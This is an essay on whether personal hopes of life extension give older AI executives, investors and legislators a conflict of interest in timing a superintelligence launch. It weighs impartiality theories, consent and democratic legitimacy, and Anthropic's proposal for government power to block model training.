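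Under the European Parliament's code of conduct, private interests that can create a conflict include family and emotional life. But members have no conflict if they benefit only as part of the general public or a broad class of people. A member who hoped that faster AI would extend her life would almost certainly come under that exception, because she would expect any resulting treatments to reach millions of others.

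The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, which applies to public servants in the Australian state of Victoria, is broader. Under it, a conflict exists if a private interest could influence how someone performs their duties, or if people could reasonably think so. On a plain reading, this could include a strong personal stake in living longer. But the wording is hard to apply, because almost any private interest could influence somebody.

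Many of these rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than other interests, and therefore easier to regulate fairly. The National Academies committee gave this reason and said that money is not necessarily more corrupting. An ethics officer can look up an official's shareholding, but to measure his survival stake she would need his medical records, his estimate of launch risk and an honest account of how much he wants to live to 120.

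### Sam Altman's stake in Retro Biosciences

An investment in longevity can create an ordinary financial conflict, and Altman's $180 million stake in Retro Biosciences is the best-known case among AI leaders. In January 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that OpenAI had built a model called GPT-4b micro for Retro. Researchers used it to redesign the Yamanaka factors, a set of proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that the redesigned proteins had increased markers of this change more than fiftyfold in laboratory tests.

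No money changed hands, according to the magazine, but the work could make Retro more valuable and help it hire staff and raise funds. OpenAI responded that Altman had not been directly involved and that it never based decisions on his other investments.

The case easily fits the standard analysis. As chief executive, Altman has a duty to use OpenAI's staff and computing power for OpenAI's purposes. His secondary interest is the value of his Retro shares, which OpenAI's choice of scientific partners could affect. This does not mean that he did anything wrong. Retro may have been an excellent partner, and a company that wants to show what its models can do in biology has good reason to work with a specialist.

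OpenAI's statement that Altman stayed out of the project is more useful than its assurance that his investments never affect decisions. If he did stay out, he had less opportunity to favour Retro, though employees would still know that their chief executive had invested a fortune in it. The assurance concerns his motives, which outsiders cannot check, and the National Academies committee thought such assurances missed the point.

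Company law has a more useful way to handle such deals. According to Rodwin, American law once banned all self-dealing by company insiders but now allows it if independent directors or a majority of shareholders know about the conflict, find the deal fair and approve it. OpenAI followed this approach when it announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024. It disclosed that Altman owned Reddit shares, and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

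If Altman sold his Retro shares, the financial conflict would disappear, but any personal hope of benefiting from longevity research would be as strong as before. The shares also give him no obvious financial reason to want superintelligence sooner. He gains as a shareholder if OpenAI helps Retro, and it can do that with today's models. He might lose money if superintelligence arrived so soon that it found better treatments before Retro had anything to sell. The case therefore shows that an AI leader can have a conflict of interest involving longevity, but it is poor evidence that such an interest affects the pace of AI.

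### Company safeguards that look only at money

AI companies have designed their own safeguards around money too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's account of the company's filing to go public in October 2026. When OpenAI set up its first profit-making arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of its board members could have a financial stake in that arm, and that those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the company's mission.

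The ban on stock is useful because a trustee with a large holding would gain from anything that raised the share price, including a hasty release, and because share ownership is easy to check. But the ban would allow an 80-year-old trustee who longs for a cure and exclude a 40-year-old who has little to gain from speed but keeps a small block of shares.

Anthropic could not easily have fixed this, because asking trustees about their health would be intrusive, and they could easily answer a question about their hopes dishonestly. Still, "financially disinterested" is a narrower description than "disinterested". The ban on stock removes only one source of pressure for speed, which matters to anyone relying on the trustees to resist that pressure.

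### The objection that everyone ages

Everyone ages, and most people want to go on living. If that were enough to create a conflict of interest, almost nobody could vote on hospitals, clean air or road safety. Exceptions for interests shared by a broad class of people avoid this problem. A legislator who gains only what everyone else gains has little reason to put himself ahead of the public. Davis can reach the same result through the word "special", because an interest that everybody shares is not special to anyone.

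But people don't share this interest equally. An American man's annual risk of death is almost ten times as high at 75 as at 45, which is why the two men in the worked example want different launch dates. A clean air law might help one of them more than the other but would be unlikely to hurt either, whereas changing the launch date can help either man at the other's expense.

Even so, a large difference in what people gain does not usually count as a conflict. A very rich senator may save thousands of times as much from an income tax cut as the average voter, yet he can vote on it because it applies to everyone. Ethics advisers to at least one American state legislature have been stricter, asking whether a member would gain more from a bill than other members. By that standard, a tenfold difference might matter. But voters can find out roughly how rich a senator is and hold it against him,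 while they usually know nothing about his health or his hopes for AI.

The Office of Government Ethics' *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014) has federal ethics officers ask whether the class in question is "discrete and identifiable from the general population". Americans over 70 are easy to identify, but there are tens of millions of them with little else in common, so they look more like the general population than like an industry. A far smaller group of people are likely to die within a decade or two, expect superintelligence to save them and can influence its launch date. They have a special interest that older people in general do not, but nobody could identify them from public records.

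An interest that many people share could still skew a body's decisions if most of its members had it to an unusual degree. Senators are much older on average than the voting public, so if they did expect AI to extend their lives, they would have a stronger personal interest in speed than the public, and these interests would not cancel out within the chamber. But the standard analysis is about one person's position, and each senator would share theirs with millions of other people of the same age, so the problem would be the make-up of the Senate. For interests of this kind, Bero and Grundy recommend choosing a more varied panel instead of excluding individuals.

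On the worked example's assumptions, the younger heads of AI companies have as personal an interest in delay as an older investor has in speed. Their interest attracts less suspicion, presumably because it happens to favour caution, but anyone who thinks a short life expectancy creates a conflict of interest has to explain why a long one does not.

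## Whether anyone can judge the timing impartially

In the worked example, the man of 75 has an interest in launching immediately, and the man of 45 has an interest in waiting eleven years. Replacing every older decision-maker with a younger one would move the launch towards the date that suits younger people but would not make the choice impartial.

Bostrom sees a danger in leaving the launch to people who are neither very old nor very sick. They would have reason to wait, and by the time they grew old, younger people who also had reason to wait might have replaced them, so the launch might never happen. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad freedom to choose the date.

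Young and old can have opposing interests in ordinary health policy too. In *Justice between Age Groups* (1983), the philosopher Norman Daniels notes that young people might prefer to spend money on prevention, such as controlling health hazards, while older people may not live long enough to benefit. He adds that people's moral judgements about such choices may reflect the interests of their own age group. The same may be true of judgements about AI safety work, since older people may not live long enough to benefit from that either.

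The younger man, who is 45, has a personal interest in the delay, so his preference isn't neutral, even though waiting can look like doing nothing. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and a failed launch would kill people, whereas during a delay they would die of disease. That is a serious reason for caution, but people of any age can give it, and it doesn't make him impartial. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 680 million people would die during the eleven-year delay he prefers.

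A middle-aged decision-maker would not be neutral either. On the same assumptions, a 60-year-old man would want to wait four or five years because that delay would suit his own interests.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Philosophers and economists have tried to define impartiality by imagining a person who has to choose without knowing whom the choice will help. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces one version to the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi. Their observer compares possible societies as if they had an equal chance of being each person in them. If the observer follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the best society is the one with the highest average welfare.

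An observer with an equal chance of being either man in the worked example would wait about two years, like the father who cares equally about himself and his son. But most people are much younger than 75. If the observer could be anyone now alive, and everyone received treatment on launch day, the best wait would be about nine years. The observer would launch immediately only if launch risk were already below about 7%.

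Harsanyi thought the observer should judge each person's position by that person's own tastes. An old man who would hate to live to 150 would then add little to the case for speed, while an old woman who longed to would add a lot.

Mongin argues that impartiality alone does not lead to Harsanyi's conclusion. People can be impartial while knowing their own position, and even those who don't know it need not treat every position as equally likely. People also differ in how much risk they will accept, and impartiality does not determine whose attitude the observer should adopt. Two observers who knew nothing about their own ages could therefore choose different launch dates because one was more cautious.

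The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people know even less, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. They agree on principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts about psychology, economics and biology, but nothing about their own wealth, talents or values, or their society's history. Rawls thought that people who knew their own circumstances would favour principles that suited them. Unlike Harsanyi, he also objected to taking people's existing desires as given, because an unjust society may have shaped them.

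Rawls designed the veil of ignorance for choosing the basic rules of a society, so using it to choose a launch date goes beyond its original purpose. He expected people behind the veil to make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. If the worst-off are those with the least chance of a long life, maximin favours the date that is best for the oldest and sickest, but if the worst-off are those who die youngest, it gives more weight to the children whom a failed launch would kill.

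Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. On the first reading, for example, people behind the veil would launch today to spare one gravely ill man a small loss, even if waiting a year would greatly improve the chances of billions of others.

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, but not absolute priority. According to *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2025), she bases that weight on how people behind the veil would treat risks within their own lives. Anyone applying her approach to an AI launch would still have to decide who was worse off.

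### Choosing without knowing your age

Daniels wanted a test for conflicts between age groups. He points out that age differs from race or sex because most people pass through every age. If it lasts long enough, a health system that takes from the young and gives to the old moves resources from one part of each person's life to another. He suggests that a fair system is one that a prudent person would choose for a whole life without knowing their present age.

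Daniels compares two ways to ration expensive treatments. Under one, nobody over 70 gets them, which leaves enough money to offer several kinds to everyone younger. Under the other, doctors ignore age, but the system can afford only one kind of treatment, or has to ration several by lottery. He thinks, with some hesitation, that a prudent person would choose the age limit, because it improves their chance of reaching a normal lifespan, even though it lowers their chance of exceeding it.

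Applied to AI, this reasoning seems to favour delay, because an early launch risks young people's chance of a normal lifespan so that older people can live far longer than normal.

But superintelligence would be launched only once. Under a lasting age limit, a man refused treatment at 75 had a better chance of getting it at 45, whereas a man who is 75 when others delay the launch never had an earlier turn in which delay worked in his favour. Daniels considers a milder form of this complaint, from old people refused a machine that did not exist when they were young. He replies that they had first claim on the best treatments of their own youth. Superintelligence would be an extreme case of the rapid improvement in technology that, Daniels admits, makes this bargain less favourable.

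His test also requires people to assume they will live a normal lifespan. In *Ageing and terminal illness*, Davies explains the philosopher Hugh Lazenby's objection that the method fails without this assumption. A young person who might die early cannot treat benefits for the old as savings for her own future. The assumption is especially unhelpful in disputes over a launch date, because people disagree mainly about who will die before the treatment arrives.

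Daniels's approach is more useful for lasting rules, such as how much safety evidence a developer must produce before each new release. People would live under such a rule when young and when old, so they could ask what they would want from it over a whole life. This works only if no release causes extinction, because otherwise people would not live to grow old under the rule.

### Counting people not yet born

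Everyone who could judge the launch date is alive, and so has an interest in it that future people lack. Someone who would be born in 2150 can't gain from a launch in 2026 instead of 2040, except through its effect on the world she inherits, but she would never exist if the launch killed everyone.

Counting future people weighs heavily against risking extinction for the sake of anyone now alive. In the worked example, waiting eleven years cuts launch risk from 20% to 6.3%. If 100 billion more people would be born provided humanity survived, the delay would lead to almost 14 billion more births on average, far more than the 680 million people who would die while waiting. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a general argument of this kind. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* describes their argument that the long-term future could be so much larger than the near future that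 the best ways to improve it are vastly better than the best ways to help people soon.

Future people would not want to wait forever, because war or disease could also cause extinction. If such dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and only humanity's survival mattered, the best wait in the worked example would be about 29 years. Launch risk would by then be just under 1%.

| Whose interests decide | Best wait in the worked example |
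|---|---|
| A man of 75 | None |
| A man of 60 | 4 or 5 years |
| A man of 45 | 11 years |
| Either man of 75 or 45, with equal chances | 2 years |
| Anyone now alive, with equal chances | About 9 years |
| Humanity's survival only | About 29 years |

Some people think possible people should not count, because someone who is never born cannot suffer a loss. Bostrom leaves them out of his calculations, but wrote in an online discussion of his paper that he would not endorse this view all things considered. He described it as one possible group in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views share influence over a decision. He had planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations too, but set that aside because the paper was already long.

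Many living people care about future people, so leaving future people out of the calculation does not remove the issue. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this point in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), a reply to Bostrom. He objects that the calculations measure how long and how well people would live but not most of the other things they want. Bostrom has answered similar critics that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

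*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how the risk of death affects people's patience, distinguishes individual death from extinction in a way that weakens Bostrom's comparison with surgery. People can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. A patient who dies in an operation usually leaves a family behind, and may have accepted the risk partly for that reason.

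Rawls also includes future people by asking which principles the present generation would want all earlier generations to have followed. If each of the last ten generations had accepted a 20% risk of extinction to benefit itself, humanity would have had only about an 11% chance of surviving to the present. A defender of an early launch could fairly reply that superintelligence would help later generations as well, and that a successful launch need happen only once. But that is a reason to launch for everyone's sake, not a reason to hurry the launch so that people who are now 75 can benefit.

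### Whether the old have a stronger claim

A person can want speed for the sake of the old without being biased, because there may be good moral reasons to give old people's interests extra weight. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier AI launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch.

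In the worked example, if the older man's chance of a long life were given double weight, the best wait would fall from two years to one. With triple weight, the best choice would be to launch now.

Bostrom argues that the youth of poor countries' populations does not fully make up for their shorter lives, so it is not a reason to expect the world's poor to benefit from delay. The gap in life expectancy at birth can exceed 25 years. When he compares the average years people have left, the gap is much smaller, but it does not disappear.

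His argument also depends on whether the old really are worse off. He considers four ways to count.

| What counts | Who is worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | The old | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Total years of life | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Years up to about 70 (the "full cup") | People who may not reach 70 | Much later |

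Bostrom rejects counting only the years already lived. He gives the example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30. One dose of a drug is available, and it would let either patient live to 50. Giving the 10-year-old a stronger claim merely because he has lived less seems wrong to Bostrom. He thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is slightly stronger.

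The example is persuasive, but it differs from an AI launch in two ways. Both patients would die at the same age without the drug, and treating one does not endanger the other. An early launch could save a man of 80 only by exposing a child of 10 to a risk of dying at 10.

Total years seem a fairer measure, but whether they favour the old depends on medical progress. On today's death rates alone, expected total lifespan rises with age, because older people have already survived what kills some of the young. Bostrom gets the opposite result for most people in rich countries by assuming that medicine will keep improving at its recent rate. The young then benefit from decades of progress, and people of about 80 have the shortest expected lives. If that progress stalled, counting total years would favour the young, and so a later launch.

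The full-cup view, which Bostrom rejects, favours the young because years after about 70 are supposed to add little to a life.

The fair innings view gives priority to the young for a different reason. The philosopher John Harris discussed it in 1985, and the economist Alan Williams developed it in 1997. On this view, everyone is entitled to something like a normal lifespan, and those who would otherwise miss it should come first when treatment is scarce. A man of 85 may value another year as much as anyone, but he has already had a normal lifespan.

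This reverses much of the prioritarian argument. People who are dying young, such as a 45-year-old with advanced cancer, have the strongest claims to an early launch, and a healthy man of 80 has a much weaker one. Healthy young people have a strong claim to delay, because a failed launch would deprive them of most of a normal life.

Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair share of life would presumably grow to match. A man who died at 80 just before a successful launch might then seem to have missed most of his fair share, although he had more than his share by the standards of his own time. Supporters of the fair innings argument would have to say which standard applies, and their answer could determine whether his claim was weak or very strong.

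Priority for people who die young also has limits. Davies points out that some young, terminally ill patients are among the worst off, but no amount of resources would help them much. A child who will die next month gains nothing from a launch next year, so her misfortune is not a reason to hurry.

People who have lived long lives still have some claim to fair treatment. In a doctoral thesis on equality between generations, Bidadanure argues that comparing complete lives cannot explain why some inequalities between age groups are unjust. If a country left all its old people in misery, and each generation suffered in turn, it would treat everyone equally over a lifetime, but most people would still find this wrong.

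An older leader who favours speed may be applying a principle that reasonable people share, that the old should have priority. This would be easier to believe if he also gave them priority when he had nothing to gain, for example when his own company's taxes paid for their care.

### A suspect motive and a sound argument

Suppose an 80-year-old investor who badly wants to live longer uses Bostrom's prioritarian argument to call for an earlier launch. His wish may explain why he likes the argument, but it doesn't affect whether the old are worse off or whether the worse off deserve priority, so the argument is as strong as it would be if a 30-year-old made it.

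Dismissing arguments because of their authors' interests would also rule out most arguments. Häggström, who opposes rushing, gives his age as 58. In the worked example, a self-interested man of that age would wait five or six years, so Häggström's caution also serves his own interests. Williams was nearly 70 when he argued that people who had already had a normal lifespan should have a weaker claim. It is hard to accuse him of self-interest, but his argument could still be wrong.

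Motives matter more when other people have to take someone's word. If a chief executive argues that a 2% launch risk justifies launching now, anyone can check the arithmetic. But if he bases the 2% figure on confidential test results, people who can't see them have to rely on his judgement. The younger man in the worked example would launch now at 2% but not at 20%, so the decision could depend on how fairly the executive has read the results.

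A motive can also affect which arguments someone makes. A person arguing for speed may be correct on every point and still leave out the children whom a failed launch would kill. Häggström makes a related complaint about Bostrom, whom he holds responsible for choosing to publish on living people first and leaving future generations for later. Such omissions do not make the published calculations wrong, so the remedy is to add the missing considerations.

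Suspicions about people's motives are also a poor guide to what they will do. Häggström suspected that Dario Amodei was prone to motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money, and worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage him to press ahead. Later in 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, though that does not show what his motives were.

It can still be reasonable to ask for a second judge. A patient whose surgeon owns the clinic may want another surgeon's opinion before an operation, without believing that the first is dishonest or that the operation is a mistake. The patient loses a little time if the first surgeon is right, but the second opinion may save the patient's life if the first surgeon's interest has influenced him.

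The second judge should have a different stake from the first. Two 75-year-olds who hope for life extension could make the same mistake, and so could a 75-year-old and a 45-year-old who both own shares in the developer. An opinion against its author's interest, such as a call for delay from an old man who expects superintelligence to save him, is especially informative.

If an older and a younger judge read the same evidence and disagree about when to launch, they can compare their estimates of the risk. If the estimates differ, a third person can look for evidence that one of them has over- or underrated. If both put the risk at 20% but still want different dates, more safety data may not settle their disagreement, because it is about whose interests should count for more.

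## Whether such decisions are legitimate for everyone else

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others or put them at risk, and a person or body can have it without being impartial. Members of the US Congress cannot be impartial about their own salaries, but the laws they pass to set them are valid because the Constitution gives Congress that power. The Twenty-seventh Amendment only delays any change until after the next House election, which gives voters a chance to react.

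An AI executive could have no personal stake in the launch date and judge the launch risk perfectly, and a woman in Lagos could still ask who gave him the right to risk her life. Replacing him with someone more disinterested would not answer her question.

The legitimacy of a leader's decision depends more on whether the people at risk agreed to it, had a say in it, or elected the leader than on whether the leader wants to live longer. Wanting to live longer does not by itself make the decision illegitimate, but it could weaken each of these sources of legitimacy in a different way.

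### Consent to the risk

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, with a taxi driver who asks the family in the back whether he should jump the gap in a bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, and far more lives are at stake than in the taxi. The driver also asked his passengers, while Altman asked few if any of the eight billion people he might have been putting at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

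GPT-5 did not kill anyone, but Häggström's comparison fits superintelligence better. It is also less one-sided than he suggests, because superintelligence might offer some people much more than five minutes. An old or sick person who hopes for life extension is like a passenger having a heart attack on the way to hospital, who might beg the driver to jump. But the passenger can accept the risk only for herself, not for the other people in the car.

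People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development over a chance of extinction below 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even if people had knowingly accepted the first release, that would not mean they had accepted the other 34.

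In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that individual consent does not work for large projects. Nobody could carry out a project that affected many people if each of them had a veto, but without a veto they could not opt out, so it would be misleading to speak of informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom the following year, he asks more specifically for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

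No institution could hold a worldwide vote on the pace of AI development today. Roughly 2.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are under 18. If children can't consent, about 70% of adults would have to agree to make up a bare majority of the whole population.

A majority vote would not be neutral about timing either. The world's median adult is in their early forties. On the worked example's assumptions, including American death rates, a self-interested man of 42 would wait about twelve years. That is three years longer than would be best for someone with an equal chance of being anyone now alive, because each person gets one vote, however much they stand to lose.

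A leader's personal stake in surviving could undermine consent even if everyone voted. John Moore was a leukaemia patient whose doctor used his cells to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. In his case, the Supreme Court of California held in 1990 that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any personal interest, financial or scientific, that might affect his medical judgement. Voters could make a similar complaint if they approved an early launch on the advice of leaders who privately hoped it would save their own lives. They could complain even if the advice was sound, because they might have wanted a second opinion had they known. But the complaint depends on what the leaders hoped for, which can't be inferred from their ages alone.

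### Nobody has agreed to wait, either

Delay also harms people who never consented to it. About 62 million people die each year, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. Häggström's proposal makes waiting the default, so a majority who have time to wait could impose the delay on a minority who don't.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls for slower AI development, although he has personal reasons to take the harm of delay seriously. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable soon afterwards, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If earlier generations had delayed medical research, he might be dead.

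A doctor needs consent to operate but not to leave a patient alone, which seems to favour waiting. But a government that forbids a launch also stops a willing developer from offering a treatment to people who want it. American courts have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer at 21 after failing to get an experimental drug, and a group her father founded sued for terminally ill patients' right to such drugs. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution gave them no such right.

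Many people sympathise with patients like her, and in 2018 Congress passed a "right to try" law that made some unapproved drugs easier to get. The best argument for such a law is that the drug endangers only the patient who chooses it. An 80-year-old who wants an early launch can't make that argument, because the launch would also endanger his neighbour's children.

A fatal launch is irreversible, unlike a delay, which voters can end whenever they like. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to launch, though the deaths from delay still matter. Delay also changes who has a say, since each year around 130 million people worldwide turn 18 and can start to speak for themselves, while 62 million die.

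### Children and others without a vote

If no choice has everyone's consent, a fair procedure might at least give everyone a say. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin examined the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in making it. The principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepts that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

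Giving the whole world a say in an AI launch is fairly natural, since the worst outcome would kill people in every country and the best might cure diseases everywhere. The same idea sounds absurd for a decision about taxes in Ohio.

Goodin knew that a worldwide vote was unlikely and considered two alternatives. A country could limit what it does to outsiders, or compensate them for the effects. Nobody could compensate the victims of a launch that killed everyone, so only limits would help. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so their government has a better claim to restrain American companies than to authorise a launch that endangers the other 96%. Restraint would also harm foreigners if it delayed a cure they wanted, but it would not expose them to a new danger.

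Children have no vote even in their own country. About 73 million Americans are under 18, more than a fifth of the population. Adults usually justify excluding them by saying that children lack judgement and that parents and other adults will look after their interests. The second reason is weaker when the interests of adults and children conflict. In the worked example, a self-interested boy of 10 would wait more than 20 years for a safer launch, about twice as long as the man of 45 would.

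Parents and grandparents often put children's safety before their own. But children still have to rely on their goodwill, and adults' having a large stake in their own survival would strain it. Young adults' votes only partly solve this, since even a 25-year-old's interests differ somewhat from a child's. Voting can also fail people who are dying, who may be too ill to use their right to vote or may die before the next election.

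### What voters authorise when they elect someone

An elected government can have authority without voters approving each decision, and some of its decisions would surprise them. The closest precedent Häggström finds for an AI launch is the first test of a nuclear bomb, in July 1945. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but their 1946 report still called for more work. The Americans who re-elected Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 did not know the bomb project existed. Harry Truman, who was president by the time of the test, had learned the details only after Roosevelt's death in April. The government had legal authority for the test, but voters had not agreed to it.

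Voters have authorised very few decisions about superintelligence either. They last elected about a third of the US Senate in November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and those senators' terms run until January 2029.

"Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?" (1999), by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, explains why this kind of gap matters. It defends descriptive representation, in which representatives share important characteristics or experiences with the people they represent, though Mansbridge does not think a legislature must resemble the population in every respect. She argues that resemblance is especially useful when a group distrusts its representatives, or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and candidates have not yet taken clear positions on them. On such issues, representatives have no promises to follow and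 tend to fall back on their own experience. Resemblance can also help where a history of exclusion has made people doubt that a group's members are fit to govern, or has damaged the legislature's standing with the group.

Young people's interest in the launch date fits the description of an uncrystallised interest well because it is new, it cuts across party lines, and few candidates have ever had to say how much extinction risk they would accept for faster medical progress. A 75-year-old senator who has to improvise an answer may find it easier to imagine a patient who would die during a delay than a schoolchild who could safely wait. Curry and Haydon's research supports this possibility, since members' own ages mattered on subjects that got little press coverage but not on heavily covered ones.

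The argument from past exclusion fits young people much less well. The Constitution bars people under 25 from the House and under 30 from the Senate, but anyone who lives long enough gets past those limits, whereas a woman denied the vote in 1900 could not gain it by getting older. Mansbridge also warns that descriptive representation can encourage people to assume that everyone in a group thinks alike. Some of the keenest supporters of fast AI development are young men, so a Senate with more young men would not necessarily be more cautious.

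An elected legislator keeps her authority to make decisions about AI development even when her own survival may depend on them. But that authority is weaker on questions voters have never considered, and those are also the questions on which her own interest can influence her most.

### The complaint about rule by the old

The suspicion about AI is part of a wider complaint that old people have too much power in the United States. Samuel Moyn, a legal historian at Yale, makes that complaint in *Older Americans Are Hoarding America's Potential*, a New York Times essay published in April 2026 ahead of his book *Gerontocracy in America*. He thinks presidents and politicians are too old, but that the less visible problem is the age of the people who vote and own things. He writes that older people are owed care and deserve a say in a future they may not live to see, but that they now have far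 more than a fair share of control over it.

Many Americans agree with him about politicians. In CNN's July poll, 58% saw the number of members over 70 as a major problem, according to PBS's *Author on American Old-igarchy* (2026), and Roll Call reports that only 8% saw no problem.

The obvious argument for legitimacy is that voters know how old these politicians are and elect them anyway. In a typical election, well over 90% of House members who seek reelection win. Voters can also remove older members. In the 2026 primaries, John Larson of Connecticut, 78, lost to a 47-year-old challenger, and Adriano Espaillat of New York and Shri Thanedar of Michigan, both 71, lost to millennials.

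This is a good answer to the claim that older legislators hold power against the public's will, but it is less convincing as an answer to young people, because voters are older than the public. Moyn cites estimates that the median eligible voter is about 48 and the median actual voter about 52. The median voter is 55 or 56 in elections without a presidential contest, and 65 in primaries. Larson, Espaillat and Thanedar all represented safely Democratic districts, where the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. In such districts, people around retirement age and older have about as much influence as everyone younger combined.

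Most young adults can vote in primaries, so they share responsibility for who holds office. But Moyn points out that voting requirements are harder on people who move often, and children can't vote at all. Re-election is also weak evidence that voters support a senator's views on AI, because someone who backs a senator over abortion or farm subsidies can't separately vote against the senator's view of the risk of launching AI.

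Generations' *When a Yale Professor Calls Older Americans the Problem*, written on behalf of people who work with older adults, calls Moyn's whole complaint plain ageism and notes that he is 54. Moyn accepts that ageism is a serious problem but thinks old people can be treated unfairly and still have too much power.

According to the introduction to Moyn's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026), he thinks older Americans lack urgency about the country's most pressing problems. He gives climate change as an example in the essay. People who suspect older leaders of rushing AI are making the opposite complaint, that they have too much urgency. A short time horizon could in principle cause both faults, depending on whether older people expected to benefit in time. But older Americans have told pollsters that they want more caution on superhuman AI than younger people do, so a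 country ruled by the old might develop AI more slowly.

### Executives and investors whom the public did not choose

Shareholders and directors appoint company heads, who therefore have no electoral mandate. The people who would die in a failed launch have no vote on whether those executives stay.

An executive's wish to live longer makes only a limited difference to the legitimacy of their decisions. Without it, other possible motives for continuing would remain, and so would the objection that nobody outside the company gave them permission. Häggström suggests several explanations for why companies press ahead despite the risk, and age is not among them. Leaders may think that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't, or that the world will be safer if their own company gets there first. They may also be overconfident about solving the safety problems, or be responding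 to market pressure.

Sincerity does not settle whether such decisions are legitimate either. Dave Karpf, a political scientist who studies technology companies, believes that Amodei's concern about AI risk is genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that this concern comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also thinks that outside evaluators inside an AI company will be ineffective unless a government backs them, because they will be outmatched or end up working for the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before both collapsed.

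An executive could reply that his company obeys the law and that elected legislators can change it. That is true, so much of a company's authority to take risks comes from what legislators have chosen not to forbid. If older legislators were reluctant to regulate AI because faster development might help them live longer, younger executives would have more freedom to take risks, even if they had no such stake themselves.

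Investors' influence depends on money, and older people have most of it. Moyn reports that in 2019, Americans under 40 made up 37% of the population and held 5% of the wealth, while an equally large group aged over 54 held 72%. Anyone with savings can now buy Anthropic shares, but share ownership gives a say in proportion to wealth. Leaving the pace of AI development to investors would therefore favour older people much more than leaving it to voters, who get one vote each, and the public can't remove investors.

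### Whether an older legislature should be able to block training

At the end of November 2026, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would take part of this decision away from companies. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it would allow "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Parekh's *AI* (2026) adds that the testers could block a company's internal training as well as its public releases. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

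The plan would move power from Amodei, who is 43, towards a Congress whose members are, on average, at least 15 years older. Anyone who thinks that age gives decision-makers a dangerous interest in faster AI development might object.

The objection is weaker than it looks because the new power can only be used to stop launches. If every senator over 70 secretly wanted an early launch to be cured, they could leave the power unused, and companies would go ahead as they do now, but they could not force a company to launch sooner. If older legislators are instead more cautious, as polls of older voters might suggest, they would use the power more often. The harm would then be deaths from delay, and an elected body has a better claim than a company to decide how many of those to accept.

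An older Congress that wanted speed could still do harm in two ways. It could pass a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws. Amodei wants to prevent this by making federal law a minimum that states could exceed in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Congress could also set the capability thresholds so high that no model ever reached them, which would let companies say they were regulated without facing any restrictions.

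Legislators would not make most of the individual decisions, because Congress is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He now recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is too short for Congress to debate each model, so it would have to leave the decisions to officials. Most of those officials would answer to the president, and Trump opposes slowing AI development. A 45-year-old president who shared his worry about competition with China could just as easily decline to use the power to delay models.

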